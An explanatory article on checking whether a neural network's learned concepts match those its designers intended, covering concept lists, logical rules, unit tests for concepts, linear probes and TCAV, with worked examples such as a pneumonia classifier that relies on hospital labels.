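# Checking whether a model's learned concepts match the concepts its designers intended

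## What a concept check compares

A concept check compares the concepts that a trained neural network has formed with the concepts its designers meant it to use. A concept is a property or kind of thing that the network tells apart internally, such as "striped" or "palm tree". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Engineers choose the training examples and the procedure that adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers fit those examples, and the network forms its concepts during this process. It can therefore pass every test its designers give it for reasons they would reject.

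Suppose two hospitals pool their chest X-rays to train a classifier for pneumonia. The designers want it to detect lung opacity, the pale patches that appear where something other than air fills the lung. One hospital treats much sicker patients, and its technicians put a small lettered label in the corner of every image. The label is therefore correlated with pneumonia in the pooled data, so the classifier can raise its score by detecting the label. It will perform very well on images from these two hospitals but may fail on images from a third.

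In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia in X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% of the images were positive, and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% were. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a positive image gets a higher score than a negative one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). A network trained on both sources reached 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone, ignoring their content, gave an AUC of 0.861.

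### Activations, directions and interventions

A network processes an image in layers. Each layer computes numbers, called activations, from those of the previous layer. A neuron is a single position in a layer, and in the simplest case it has one activation for each image.

Individual neurons are hard to study because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a layer encodes more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. Researchers therefore also study directions. A layer with *d* neurons turns each image x into a list of *d* activations, h(x), which is a point in *d*-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed weighted combination of neurons. If a concept corresponds to a direction φ of length 1, the projection φ · h(x) measures how strongly the concept is present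 in the image.

In a layer of only three neurons, an X-ray might produce the activations (2, 0, 1), and the direction for the hospital's label might be (0.6, 0, 0.8). The projection is then 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. To ablate the concept, an experimenter subtracts 2 times the direction, which leaves (0.8, 0, −0.6) and a projection of 0. To steer the network towards the concept, the experimenter might add 3 times the direction, which gives (3.8, 0, 3.4) and a projection of 5. In both cases, the experimenter runs the remaining layers on the altered activations and compares the output with the original one. If the pneumonia score falls under ablation and rises under steering, that is evidence that the classifier uses this direction.

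Barez and colleagues list much evidence of concepts in real networks that no single direction captures. They treat the linear picture, in which each concept corresponds to one direction, as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

### The specification and the inventory

The designers' side of the comparison is the concept specification, their statement of which concepts the model should have and use, and which it should not use. For the X-ray classifier, the specification might be that the model should use lung opacity and should not use anything that identifies the hospital. The specification covers how concepts are used because the same concept can be right for one answer and wrong for another. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, give the example of wheels, which are a good sign of a sports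 car but should not affect whether a model classifies a picture as an ox. In the image classifier they examined, wheels counted towards "ox" because the training photographs included ox-carts.

The model's side of the comparison is the concept inventory, the list of concepts that an auditor recovers from inside the trained network. Each entry is based on a component, which is either a neuron or a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. To name a component, auditors can use a vision-language model such as CLIP, which places images and texts in one space so that an image lies near words that describe it. For example, an auditor can take the X-rays that activate a component most strongly and measure how near they lie to the words "lung opacity". Some entries may be hard to name. Barez and colleagues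 define a concept as a reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts, and on their definition it need not match any category that people have a word for.

Conformance is how closely the inventory and the model's use of it match the specification. The comparison for a single concept has several possible verdicts.

| Verdict | In the specification? | In the inventory? | In the X-ray classifier |
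|---|---|---|---|
| Expected and found | Yes, as wanted | Yes | A component responds to lung opacity |
| Missing | Yes, as wanted | No | No component responds to lung opacity |
| Unexpected | No | Yes | A component responds to the hospital's label, and nobody had thought of labels |
| Spurious | Yes, as unwanted | Yes | A component responds to the label, which goes with pneumonia in the training data but is no reason to diagnose it |
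| Harmful | Either way | Yes, and its use or its subject is a cause for concern | The label raises the pneumonia score, and patients at a third hospital get wrong results |

Verdicts can change as auditors look more closely. Dreyer and colleagues found three neurons that mattered for "ox" but matched nothing on their list of named concepts. On inspection, the neurons responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, which appeared alongside oxen in the training photographs, so their classification changed from unexpected to spurious. Designers may also discover through inspection that they forgot a concept, and add it to the wanted list.

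"Missing" is the least secure of the verdicts, because it means only that the method did not find the concept. The same classifier had no neuron for the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford, which Dreyer and colleagues took as a hint that more training images of them might help. But an inventory covers only the components the auditor chose to list, and a network can spread a concept over several neurons or layers.

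### Encoded, used and correctly named

A network can encode a concept without using it. It encodes the hospital's label if an auditor could work out from its activations whether the label is there, and it uses the label if the label affects the pneumonia score. A probe is a small classifier trained on the activations to detect one named concept. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of this kind of test for language models, describes experiments in which every training example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property.

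Zech and colleagues tested both whether X-rays reveal which hospital they came from and whether a pneumonia network uses that information. They first trained a separate network to recognise the hospital. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai, helped by a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. This proves that the information is in the images, but not that a pneumonia network uses it. They then built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rate was 5% at both, a pneumonia network had an AUC of 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC was 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.641 on those from Indiana. This pattern is hard to explain unless the network used the hospital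 to predict pneumonia. The experiment measured only outputs, so it cannot show which components of the network were responsible.

It was still unclear to Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, how to establish from a model's internals whether it uses the information it encodes. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) have since measured encoding and use separately in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, with 230,697 X-rays from one Boston hospital. For each of 24 patient characteristics, they subtracted the part of six networks' activations that a linear formula could predict from that characteristic. They then retrained a simple classifier for ten chest findings on what was left and recorded how much its AUC fell. A probe could recover the patient's sex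 with an AUC of 0.942, but removing sex lowered the classifier's AUC by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to recover, at 0.774, but removing it lowered the classifier's AUC the most, by 0.018. The drop depended mainly on how strongly a characteristic was associated with the finding in the data, and hardly at all on how easily a probe could recover it.

These losses need cautious interpretation because the subtraction removes only linear information, and a more flexible classifier could still recover sex afterwards with an AUC of 0.97. Kim and colleagues also retrained the classifier after each removal, so other signs correlated with the removed characteristic may have taken its place. Still, the gap between the two measurements is large enough that a list of encoded concepts alone is a poor guide to what drives a model's answers.

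An auditor also has to guess a component's name from examples. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron that responds to cartons but that a labelling program may call "cat", because cats often sit in cartons in the pictures that activate it most. A worse mistake could occur with the X-ray classifier. The images that most strongly activate its label component come from the hospital with the sicker patients, so most of them also show lung opacity. An auditor who looks only at those images may well name the component "lung opacity", and the check then returns "expected and found" for the fault it should have caught.

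To fix this, Bouanani and colleagues propose adding contrasting examples, which are images that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the neuron. Here those would be X-rays with opacity but no label. They also test a finished name by generating new images from it and measuring whether the neuron responds more to these than to random images.

Correctly naming the concept a feature represents does not show whether the model uses that feature. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's study of its language model Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) set out to show that, for each feature they interpreted, the concept is reliably present when the feature is active, and that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour to match.

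### Two meanings of "harmful"

Researchers call a concept harmful when using it makes predictions unreliable or unfair. The hospital's label is harmful in this way, but not in itself, since a program for sorting X-rays by hospital would need it. Dreyer and colleagues report a similar case with higher stakes. Their image classifier had a neuron for people with dark skin. This could be a reasonable way to represent some of the people in its photographs, but the neuron also counted towards the answer "steel drum".

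However, a model can be unfair without relying on such a concept. In Kim and colleagues' data, removing race from the activations lowered AUC by 0.0015 on average and hardly narrowed the gap in AUC between the best-served and worst-served racial groups, which averaged 0.069. So a check that finds no use of race does not show that the model works equally well for everyone.

The other meaning concerns what the concept is about. Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet for deception, power-seeking and bias, among other things, and showed that altering them changed the model's output. A language model, unlike an X-ray classifier, needs such concepts, if only to explain the purpose of a fraudulent email. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into the existence of these features, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.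 It would be more sensible for a specification to state when such a concept may influence the model's behavior than to require that every one be deleted.

### From single tests to a full sort

Early tools required the auditor to choose a concept to test. In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues introduced the concept activation vector, the direction a linear probe finds when a user supplies examples with and without a concept. They also introduced a score for how often moving along that direction raises the model's output for a given class. For the X-ray classifier, an auditor would collect images with and without lung opacity, find the direction and confirm that it affects the output. The classifier could pass this test while also relying on the label, and nobody would notice unless they thought to test for labels.

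Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) point out in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* that several concepts may be mildly related to a prediction while the most important one remains undiscovered. Their extreme example is a model whose answer depends on whether an odd number of yes-or-no properties hold. Someone who knows whether each property holds can reproduce every answer, but someone who is missing just one can do no better than guess.

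Methods that look for concepts without a list from the user already existed by then, and Yeh and colleagues review several. One cuts images into segments, groups similar segments and tests which groups affect the prediction. Such methods produce candidate concepts, but they do not compare the whole model with a statement of the concepts it should have learned.

SemanticLens, a method developed by Dreyer and colleagues, compares every component of a network, or of the layer under study, with two lists that the auditor writes, one of valid concepts and one of spurious ones. Components that match neither list count as unexpected, and a person then has to inspect them. The developers, most of them at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI), took their standard from engineering. Fraunhofer HHI (2025) gave the example of the Airbus A340-600 when it announced the method's publication in *Nature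 Machine Intelligence* in August 2025. The aircraft has more than four million parts, and engineers must understand and document the function of each.

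## Writing down the concepts a model should have

Nobody designs a neural network's concepts before training it, so the designers have to write a separate standard for which concepts it should have. The simplest standard is a pair of word lists like those SemanticLens uses. Designers can also write logical rules for how the concepts should relate to the model's answers, and tests that define what a network must do to count as having a concept.

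### Lists of valid and spurious concepts

For the class "ox", Dreyer and colleagues listed 16 valid phrases, including "curved horns" and "wide muzzle", and about 20 spurious ones, including "savanna" and "cart". The auditor then uses CLIP to measure how closely each component of the network matches each phrase. The wording affects the match. When Dreyer and colleagues added "photograph of a" before each label, their labelling accuracy score with one version of CLIP rose from 0.497 to 0.542, averaged over five networks and three datasets.

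Valid concepts usually come from domain knowledge, such as the checklist that dermatologists use for melanoma, and spurious ones from faults reported in earlier studies. The candidates then need pruning. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) started with the 150 most frequent tags that clinicians had written for medical mistakes and kept 49 that named concrete, reusable concepts, such as "seizure" and "hypoglycemia". It dropped vague tags, such as "medical knowledge", and tags that combined several mechanisms. A similar rule of thumb for an image model is that a person should be able to tell from a picture whether the concept is present.

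Designers also have to keep backgrounds out of the list of valid concepts, which is easy to get wrong. Dreyer and colleagues wrote about 15 valid phrases for each of 26 further classes. Those for "red fox" include "running through snow" and "camouflaged in grass", so a component that responds to snow could pass as valid for foxes, even though they count snow as a fault for "shovel".

A list should be fine-grained enough to separate concepts that ought to lead to different answers. The stripes of a zebra and those of a striped boarfish are similar in meaning, as Dreyer and colleagues point out, but they may play different roles in a network that tells the two animals apart. The entry "striped" would match both. Their ImageNet classifier had over a hundred neurons related to dogs, so the entry "dog" would explain little about how it distinguishes breeds. Finer entries also make faults more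 specific. The spurious list for "ox" contains both "person" and "indian person", and only the narrower entry shows that the fault concerns one group of people.

Even a long list can have gaps. Dreyer and colleagues' list had 56 labels, ranging from "hooves" to "Hinduism", but none matched palm trees, Indian people or watermarks. If a valid phrase is missing, a sound component is grouped with the unexpected ones and somebody spends time inspecting it. A missing spurious phrase is more serious, because a faulty component is grouped with them too and stays there unless somebody inspects it.

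No known procedure guarantees a complete list of concepts. *CUICurate* (2026) presents a system for assembling sets of related medical concepts from a thesaurus of more than 900,000. Its reference sets combine the results of several search methods, but the paper acknowledges that only an exhaustive review could rule out omissions. It also reports that such sets have no universally accepted boundaries and that people often tailor them to a particular analysis. The right list of concepts for a model probably also depends on what the model is for.

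Ambiguous words cause a different problem, since a component can match an entry in a sense the designers did not intend. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026), a guide to extracting information from clinical text, gives the example of "PE", which can mean pulmonary embolism, pulmonary edema or physical examination, among other things. How common each meaning is also matters. "CCS" can be a score for heart disease or a unit of volume, but fewer than 0.1% of its appearances refer to the score. Spelling terms out removes most of the ambiguity. For the ImageNet class "crane", which could be a bird or a machine, Dreyer and colleagues wrote phrases such as "long metal boom" and "steel cables".

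Designers can also define a concept with example images, which avoids the ambiguity of words but doesn't specify which property of the images they meant. Even when people label the concepts in the training images by hand, a network that learns directly from those labels may represent something other than what people meant by them, according to *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026).

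### Rules that connect concepts to answers

A word list can include "octagonal" as a valid concept for stop signs, but it cannot express that a sign of any other shape is not a stop sign. *Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth and Schwalbe, 2025) uses logical rules for this. Being red and octagonal is a sufficient condition, so the model should answer "stop sign" for any sign that is both. Being octagonal is a necessary condition, so the model should not give that answer for a sign of any other shape.

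*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) introduced a language for such rules called Con_spec. Its basic statement compares how strongly two concepts are present in an image. For example, wheels > ears is true of an image if the strength is 0.26 for "wheels" and 0.19 for "ears". Designers therefore don't have to choose a threshold above which a concept counts as present. However, the statement can also be true of an image that shows neither wheels nor ears.

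From this comparison, Mangal and colleagues define hasCon(x, con), which means that image x contains the concept con. It is true if con outweighs every other concept in the vocabulary:

hasCon(x, con) = (con > con₁) and (con > con₂) and … and (con > conₙ)

Taken literally, this would allow only one concept per image, because "metallic" and "wheels" cannot each outweigh the other. In practice, Mangal and colleagues compare con only with concepts irrelevant to the image, so somebody must already know roughly what the image shows.

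The language also has a statement predict(x, c), which is true if the classifier assigns image x to class c. Designers can combine these statements with "and", "or" and "not". For a classifier that distinguishes cats, dogs, birds, cars and trucks, two possible rules are:

- If an image has the concepts "metallic" and "wheels" but not "ears", the classifier should predict "truck" or "car".
- If the classifier predicts "truck", then wheels > ears should be true.

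Mangal and colleagues offer the truck rule as a way to check that the classifier predicts "truck" for the right reasons.

### Checking the truck rule

To evaluate wheels > ears inside a classifier, an auditor must find both concepts in its activations. Mangal and colleagues took a direction for each concept from CLIP, so they didn't have to collect labelled examples. They computed each direction by averaging CLIP's points for several captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object". They then fitted a map Mh + d from the classifier's activations h to CLIP's space, where M is a matrix and d is a fixed list of numbers. They chose M and d so that the mapped activations for each training image lay as close as possible to CLIP's own point for that image. They measured the strength of a concept as the cosine of the angle between the mapped activations and the concept's direction.

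They tried this on RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes, with human annotations for 18 attributes such as "wheels", "hairy" and "wet". The classifier was a ResNet18, a fairly small image network whose last hidden layer has 512 activations. It classified 96.73% of the test images correctly. The fitted map accounted for 78.6% of the variation in CLIP's points on those images.

Mangal and colleagues derived their rules from the annotations. They counted a concept as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the training images in that class had it, and they required each relevant concept to outweigh each irrelevant one. Trucks had 6 relevant concepts and 12 irrelevant ones, which gave 6 × 12 = 72 comparisons. The ten classes together gave 522. This method takes little work, but it can leave a class with very few relevant concepts. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural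 Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) lists only "wet" for frogs, and it also lists "wet" for ships.

On the test photographs of trucks, most of the 72 comparisons held at high rates, except those involving "text". But a rule can hold on every test image by coincidence, so Mangal and colleagues also attempted proofs. For each of the 512 activations, they took the lowest and highest values among the images classified as trucks. These ranges define a box in activation space. A solver searched the whole box for a point where the classifier would output "truck" even though the rule's weaker concept, such as "ears", outweighed the stronger one. If no such point exists, the rule is proved for that box. The search took at most a few seconds per rule, because both the map and the classifier's final step are linear.

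The activations can vary independently inside the box, so if the classifier's final step ignored wheels, the solver could probably weaken "wheels" without changing the answer from "truck". A proof in a large box would therefore be some evidence about which concepts the classifier uses, as well as about which ones occur together.

The rules mostly failed in large boxes. Mangal and colleagues tested only comparisons that held on over 95% of the training images, and measured how badly the worst point in the box violated each one. For trucks, "rectangular" against "patterned" was violated least, and "wheels" against "colored-eyes" much more. Violations became smaller when the box covered only correctly classified trucks, and smaller again when they split the trucks into 11 groups with a box for each. But the only boxes in which every rule held contained a single image each. They conclude that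 proofs are possible for large networks but that the properties hold only in small regions. They attribute many of the violations to points in the box that correspond to no real photograph. It is hard to tell which counterexamples matter, because nobody knows how to describe mathematically which activations real photographs produce.

A year later, Hu and colleagues, a team that includes most of the same researchers, counted how often each comparison held instead of trying to prove that it always did. The same ResNet18 correctly classified 474 of the 502 trucks in the test set. On those 474, the comparisons that held least often were "metallic" against "tail" and, again, those involving "text". Hu and colleagues took the "text" results as a sign that the network has trouble identifying text.

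However, CLIP on its own showed the same weakness in the 2024 experiments. The cause may be CLIP, or it may be the rule itself, since the 70% threshold allows up to three in ten trucks to show no text.

The rates at which comparisons hold can also help to locate an error. Hu and colleagues traced the mistake in eight of the misclassified trucks to the layers that produce the activations. For these images, ten of the truck comparisons held at rates that differed by 25 to 45 percentage points from the rates for correctly classified trucks, and eight of the ten involved "wheels" or "text". With only eight images, this is at most a hint about where to look. Hu and colleagues also warn that the concepts people supply may be incorrect.

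### What rules miss and what they cost

Dankworth and Schwalbe object that CLIP may confuse terms for similar shapes, such as "circle" and "octagon". They add that simple visual concepts may be clearest in early layers and fade before the layer that Mangal and colleagues examined. They propose instead attaching a linear probe for each concept to a suitable layer, which requires some labelled examples per concept. An auditor can then search for a tiny change to an image that breaks a rule. For example, the model might still classify the changed image as a stop sign while the probe no longer detects an octagon, which a test of the classification alone would miss.

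Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in a longer paper also titled *Attack logics, not outputs*, tried this on traffic signs, including a version of the data in which a small coloured rectangle revealed the class. They warn that a network can comply with a rule at a high rate without using it. If the probes never detect "red" and "octagonal" together, the network can never break the rule that red octagons are stop signs, even if it relies entirely on the rectangle. The necessary condition, that a stop sign must be a red octagon, would expose this, because the network would answer "stop sign" with no octagon detected. Designers should therefore write rules in both directions where they can.

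Rules can also be used outside vision. Dankworth and colleagues wrote one for a language model that looks for memory bugs in code. The rule uses five concepts and classifies code as vulnerable if a memory operation occurs together with any of four warning signs, such as a missing bounds check. They retrained the model on examples that changed whether the rule held. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of bugs it finds with the share of its alarms that are right, rose from 0.569 to 0.587, a gain smaller than the variation between training runs.

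The main requirement for writing rules is expert time, and a language model can reduce how much is needed. In *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026), GPT-5.2 drafted rules from clinical guidelines, and a team of clinicians audited and refined them. Those rules check whether the diagnosis in a written report follows from its findings, but designers could draft rules about internal concepts in the same way.

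### Tests for having a concept

Lists and rules both require a way to decide whether a network has a concept. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) takes its criteria from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. In Fodor's account, concepts act as causes and effects in the mind, apply to things in the world, combine into larger concepts and thoughts, and can be shared between people. Many are also learned, but Lovering and Pavlick did not test this criterion because few people doubt that networks learn.

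They generated images of simple shapes in 18 classes with made-up names. Each class combines one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two edge styles. A "dax", for example, is a horizontal row of ovals with smooth edges. They turned Fodor's criteria into four tests and ran them on five networks, three of which had already been trained on other images.

| Test | What the experimenters change | What a network must do to pass | Result |
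|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | One property of the image, such as the shape, with everything else fixed | Give the class name that fits the new image | All passed, with about 98% of answers right |
| Reusable | The classes in which a concept appears: a probe learns it from some classes and meets it in others | Represent the concept so that the same probe still detects it | All passed, with about 75% accuracy in the harder setting |
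| Modular | The activations, by ablating one property | Lose that property but keep the others detectable | All largely passed |
| Causal | The activations, by ablating one property | Confuse classes that differ only in that property, and no others | All failed |

The grounding result depended on the training data. When Lovering and Pavlick gave each class its own colour in 99% of the training images, the pretrained networks were right on about 75% of test images in which colour no longer helped, compared with 5.6% by chance. They point out that a system with explicit symbols could make the same kind of error after such training, so a drop in accuracy does not prove that a concept is missing.

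In the causal test, removing layout should have left a network unable to tell a "dax" from a "slup", which differ only in layout, but still able to tell a "dax" from a "blick", which differ in shape. But accuracy on the removed property stayed far above chance, and repeating the removal damaged every property at once. The networks had passed the modularity test, so a probe could no longer find the property after the same kind of ablation, but their class predictions barely got worse. The X-ray networks that Kim and colleagues studied showed a similar gap between what a network encodes and what it uses.

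Lovering and Pavlick suggest that a network might store "dax" both as a unit and as its parts, but use only the unit to make predictions. The ablation may also have been too weak, since it removed only linear information and, in the main experiments, only one direction. The test results depend on both the network and the tools used to inspect it, so either could cause a failure, and a later tool could reverse the result for the same network.

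These tests are hard to write. The grounding test needs pairs of images that differ in exactly one property, and such pairs are easy to make with generated shapes but much harder with chest X-rays. Designers also have to decide whose perception to use as the standard. When 150 people sorted the same shapes after seeing three examples of each class, the majority answer matched the official label only 63% of the time, partly because smooth and fuzzy edges were hard to tell apart.

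### Choosing a form

The two lists are a sensible starting point for a narrow classifier, because they require only words and let an auditor sort every component. Rules are worth the extra work for the few relations that matter most. In the pneumonia example, the designers could add the rule that lung opacity must outweigh the hospital's label whenever the classifier predicts pneumonia. However, an X-ray from the hospital with sicker patients may show both opacity and the label, so the rule could hold even while the classifier relies on the label. The causal test checks for this reliance, since removing opacity should impair the predictions and removing the label should not.

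Nobody can write a complete list of the concepts a general model should have. Medicine alone has a thesaurus of more than 900,000 concepts, and Dankworth and Schwalbe note that designers may not know every concept they need at training time, or may later move a model to a new domain. If the list were short, nearly everything in the model would count as unexpected, and an auditor would learn very little from that result. Designers can instead specify concepts for one use at a time, as with the five concepts for memory bugs, or take another model as the standard. Lovering and Pavlick's tests work without a complete list because an auditor can apply them to any single concept that has a name and suitable examples. A workable specification for a general model might therefore name a few concepts that matter for a given task, state when each may influence the answer, and leave the rest unspecified.

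## Testing for a concept on the list

An auditor usually tests whether a network has a particular concept from the specification by training a probe to detect it. The standard method for image models is TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors"), which combines a concept activation vector with a score. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2018) proposed both.

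### From examples to a direction

Suppose the concept is "striped" and the network classifies animals. The auditor proceeds in four steps:

1. Collect images that show stripes and images that do not. They need not come from the network's training data, and a few can be enough. In one test, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues used only 30 pictures per concept from a search engine.
2. Run every image x through the network and record the activations h(x) at one layer.
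3. Train a linear probe on the activations. It computes a score s(x) = w · h(x) + b, where w contains one weight per activation and b is a single number. It answers "striped" if the score is above 0.
4. Divide w by its length, which gives the concept activation vector φ = w / ‖w‖.

In step 3, a common choice is to pick the w and b that minimise

loss = −(1/n) Σ [ yᵢ log σ(s(xᵢ)) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − σ(s(xᵢ))) ]

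Here n is the number of images, yᵢ is 1 if image i shows stripes and 0 if it does not, and σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns a score into a probability. The loss is small when the probe gives striped images a high probability and other images a low one. The points with a score of 0 form a flat boundary in activation space, and φ is perpendicular to this boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

### From a direction to a TCAV score

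To test whether "zebra" depends on "striped", the auditor takes each photograph of a zebra and asks whether a tiny step along φ would raise the network's output for "zebra". Let g be the part of the network that turns the layer's activations into that output. The output then changes along φ at the rate

S(x) = ∇g(h(x)) · φ

where the gradient ∇g lists how fast the output rises with each activation. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this rate is positive:

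TCAV = (number of zebra images with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra images)

In a layer of two neurons, the direction for "striped" might be (0.6, 0.8). If the gradients for four zebra photographs are (2, 1), (0, 3), (1, −0.5) and (−1, 0.5), the rates are 2.0, 2.4, 0.2 and −0.2. Three of the four rates are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The score uses only the sign of each rate, so the third photograph counts as much as the second, although its rate is a twelfth as large.

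A probe trained on two random sets of images also produces a direction, which can have a high TCAV score by chance. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues therefore retrain the probe many times, typically 500, with different random images as the negative examples. They accept a result only if the scores differ reliably from 0.5. This test eliminated a high score for "dotted" in the class "zebra".

TCAV's developers also tested the method on a case where they roughly knew the right answer. They wrote captions such as "cab" into photographs and trained four networks on versions of the data that differed in how reliable the captions were. Each network's accuracy on photographs without captions showed how much it relied on the picture itself, and the TCAV scores closely matched this.

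Many concepts are harder to separate than a caption and a cab. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) generated images of coloured shapes in which only triangles could be red. "Red" got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", even though that class is not defined by colour. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so it is unlikely to have relied on red. More likely, the direction for "red" also pointed partly towards "triangle".

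The choice of layer can change the result too. In a classifier trained on ImageNet, Nicolson and colleagues found that stripes appeared to count towards "tiger" and "leopard" when tested in a late layer, but to make no difference when tested in earlier layers. The probes for stripes were more than 96% accurate in every layer tested. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers and checking whether the directions for related concepts are as similar as expected.

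### Probes trained without the concept

Auditors often judge a concept activation vector by its probe's accuracy on new images. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested whether this is a good measure. They used ResNet50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and 148 kinds of object, such as horses, cars and buildings. They trained each probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without it, and tested it on 100 of each, so guessing would be right half the time.

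For each object, they then trained a second probe on the first one's mistakes. In the case of horses, the procedure was:

1. Train an ordinary probe for "horse".
2. Run it on further images that contain no horses, until it has wrongly labelled 50 of them "horse".
3. Train a second probe with these 50 false positives as its examples of "horse".
4. Test both probes on the same new images, with and without real horses.

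The second probes were trained without any examples of their target concept, but they were right 74% of the time on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The directions of the two probes were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). The ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of only 0.44.

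A probe can classify most photographs correctly by detecting what usually surrounds an object. Many photographs of horses show pastures, so an ordinary probe may label an empty pasture "horse". A second probe trained on such mistakes can learn to detect pastures and still recognise most photographs of horses. Similarly, the false positives for "car" included many roads and buildings. An accuracy of around 80% therefore does not establish that a probe has found the intended concept.

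It is harder to say how much of the ordinary probes' accuracy came from surroundings. The first probe chose the second probe's examples, so the second probe received indirect information about horses. Even if the first direction measured only horses, but noisily, its false positives would lie far along that direction, and a second probe could partly recover the direction from them. The procedure may therefore account for some of the similarity of 0.62. Changing the surroundings gives more direct evidence.

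### Better measures and better probes

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three kinds of measure to use alongside accuracy:

- Hard accuracy is the probe's accuracy after the experimenters replace the background of each test image with a random one that does not contain the concept.
- The segmentation score is the share of the positive contributions to the probe's score that come from inside the object's outline.
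- Augmentation robustness measures how little the probe's score moves when the experimenters flip an image, remove its colour, add noise or replace its background. If Δh is the resulting change in activations, robustness is 1 minus the average of |φ · Δh| / ‖Δh‖.

They compared several probe designs on these measures. One probe's direction is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. An outline probe learns to respond where the object is, so it needs training images with the object marked. A mixed probe averages the directions of the ordinary and outline probes.

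They also tried a pooled version of each design. ResNet50 applies the same pattern detectors at every position in an image. An ordinary probe can weight a detector differently at each position, but a pooled probe gives each detector one weight for all positions. Each cell in the table shows the result without pooling, then with pooling, in percent. The accuracies differ slightly from the 81% above because they come from a separate set of five runs.

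| Probe design | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to new backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9, 84.8 | 55.1, 57.1 | 16.1, 18.6 | 93.8, 95.7 |
| Difference of averages | 80.4, 82.3 | 53.5, 53.9 | 14.3, 15.5 | 90.8, 91.3 |
| Outline | 63.3, 72.8 | 59.0, 60.7 | 23.1, 22.5 | 99.0, 99.3 |
| Mixed | 83.1, 84.8 | 57.1, 58.6 | 19.3, 20.5 | 95.7, 96.8 |

The ordinary probes were right 82.9% of the time on unaltered images but only 55.1% on images with new backgrounds, not much better than guessing. Some of this drop may instead have occurred because an object pasted onto a random background looks unlike anything in the network's training data. But the outline probes lost only about 4 points without pooling, so the new backgrounds cannot have made the objects unrecognisable in general.

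The robustness figures are less informative than they look. In a layer with many thousands of activations, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given change, so a meaningless probe would also score close to 100%.

Pooling improved almost every figure in the table. Without it, probes for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the image, possibly to detect sky. Outline probes had the highest hard accuracy, but they tended to respond to textures, such as a car's shiny metal, and missed more objects in ordinary images. A pooled mixed probe is probably the best compromise if the auditor has outlines, and a pooled ordinary probe if not. More training images also helped the ordinary and outline probes. But no design exceeded 61% hard accuracy with 50 examples of each kind, so none reliably isolated the object from its surroundings.

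### When a good detector gives a bad direction

A probe can detect the right concept and still give a misleading TCAV score. Suppose one neuron responds to stripes plus brightness, and a second responds to brightness alone. Subtracting the second activation from the first leaves only the stripe signal, so the best probe has the direction (0.71, −0.71). But adding stripes to an image changes only the first neuron, so the concept's direction is (1, 0). If a class's output equals the second neuron's activation, stripes have no effect on that output, but the output falls at a rate of 0.71 along the probe's direction for every image. The TCAV score is therefore 0, which an auditor would read as evidence that stripes count strongly against the class.

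Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, recommend the difference of averages for this reason. If average brightness is the same with and without stripes, brightness cancels out and leaves (1, 0). They tested this on images where they could add or remove a concept, such as a timestamp on a photograph of a skin lesion, and so measure its true direction. In every layer they tested, the difference of averages was closer to the true direction than an ordinary probe was, although the probe was better at detecting the concept.

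Averaging cancels only signals that are unrelated to the concept, so anything correlated with it remains, including the pasture around a horse. This explains the apparent conflict with the table above, where the difference of averages had the lowest hard accuracy. The method is therefore most suitable when the example images vary widely in everything except the concept.

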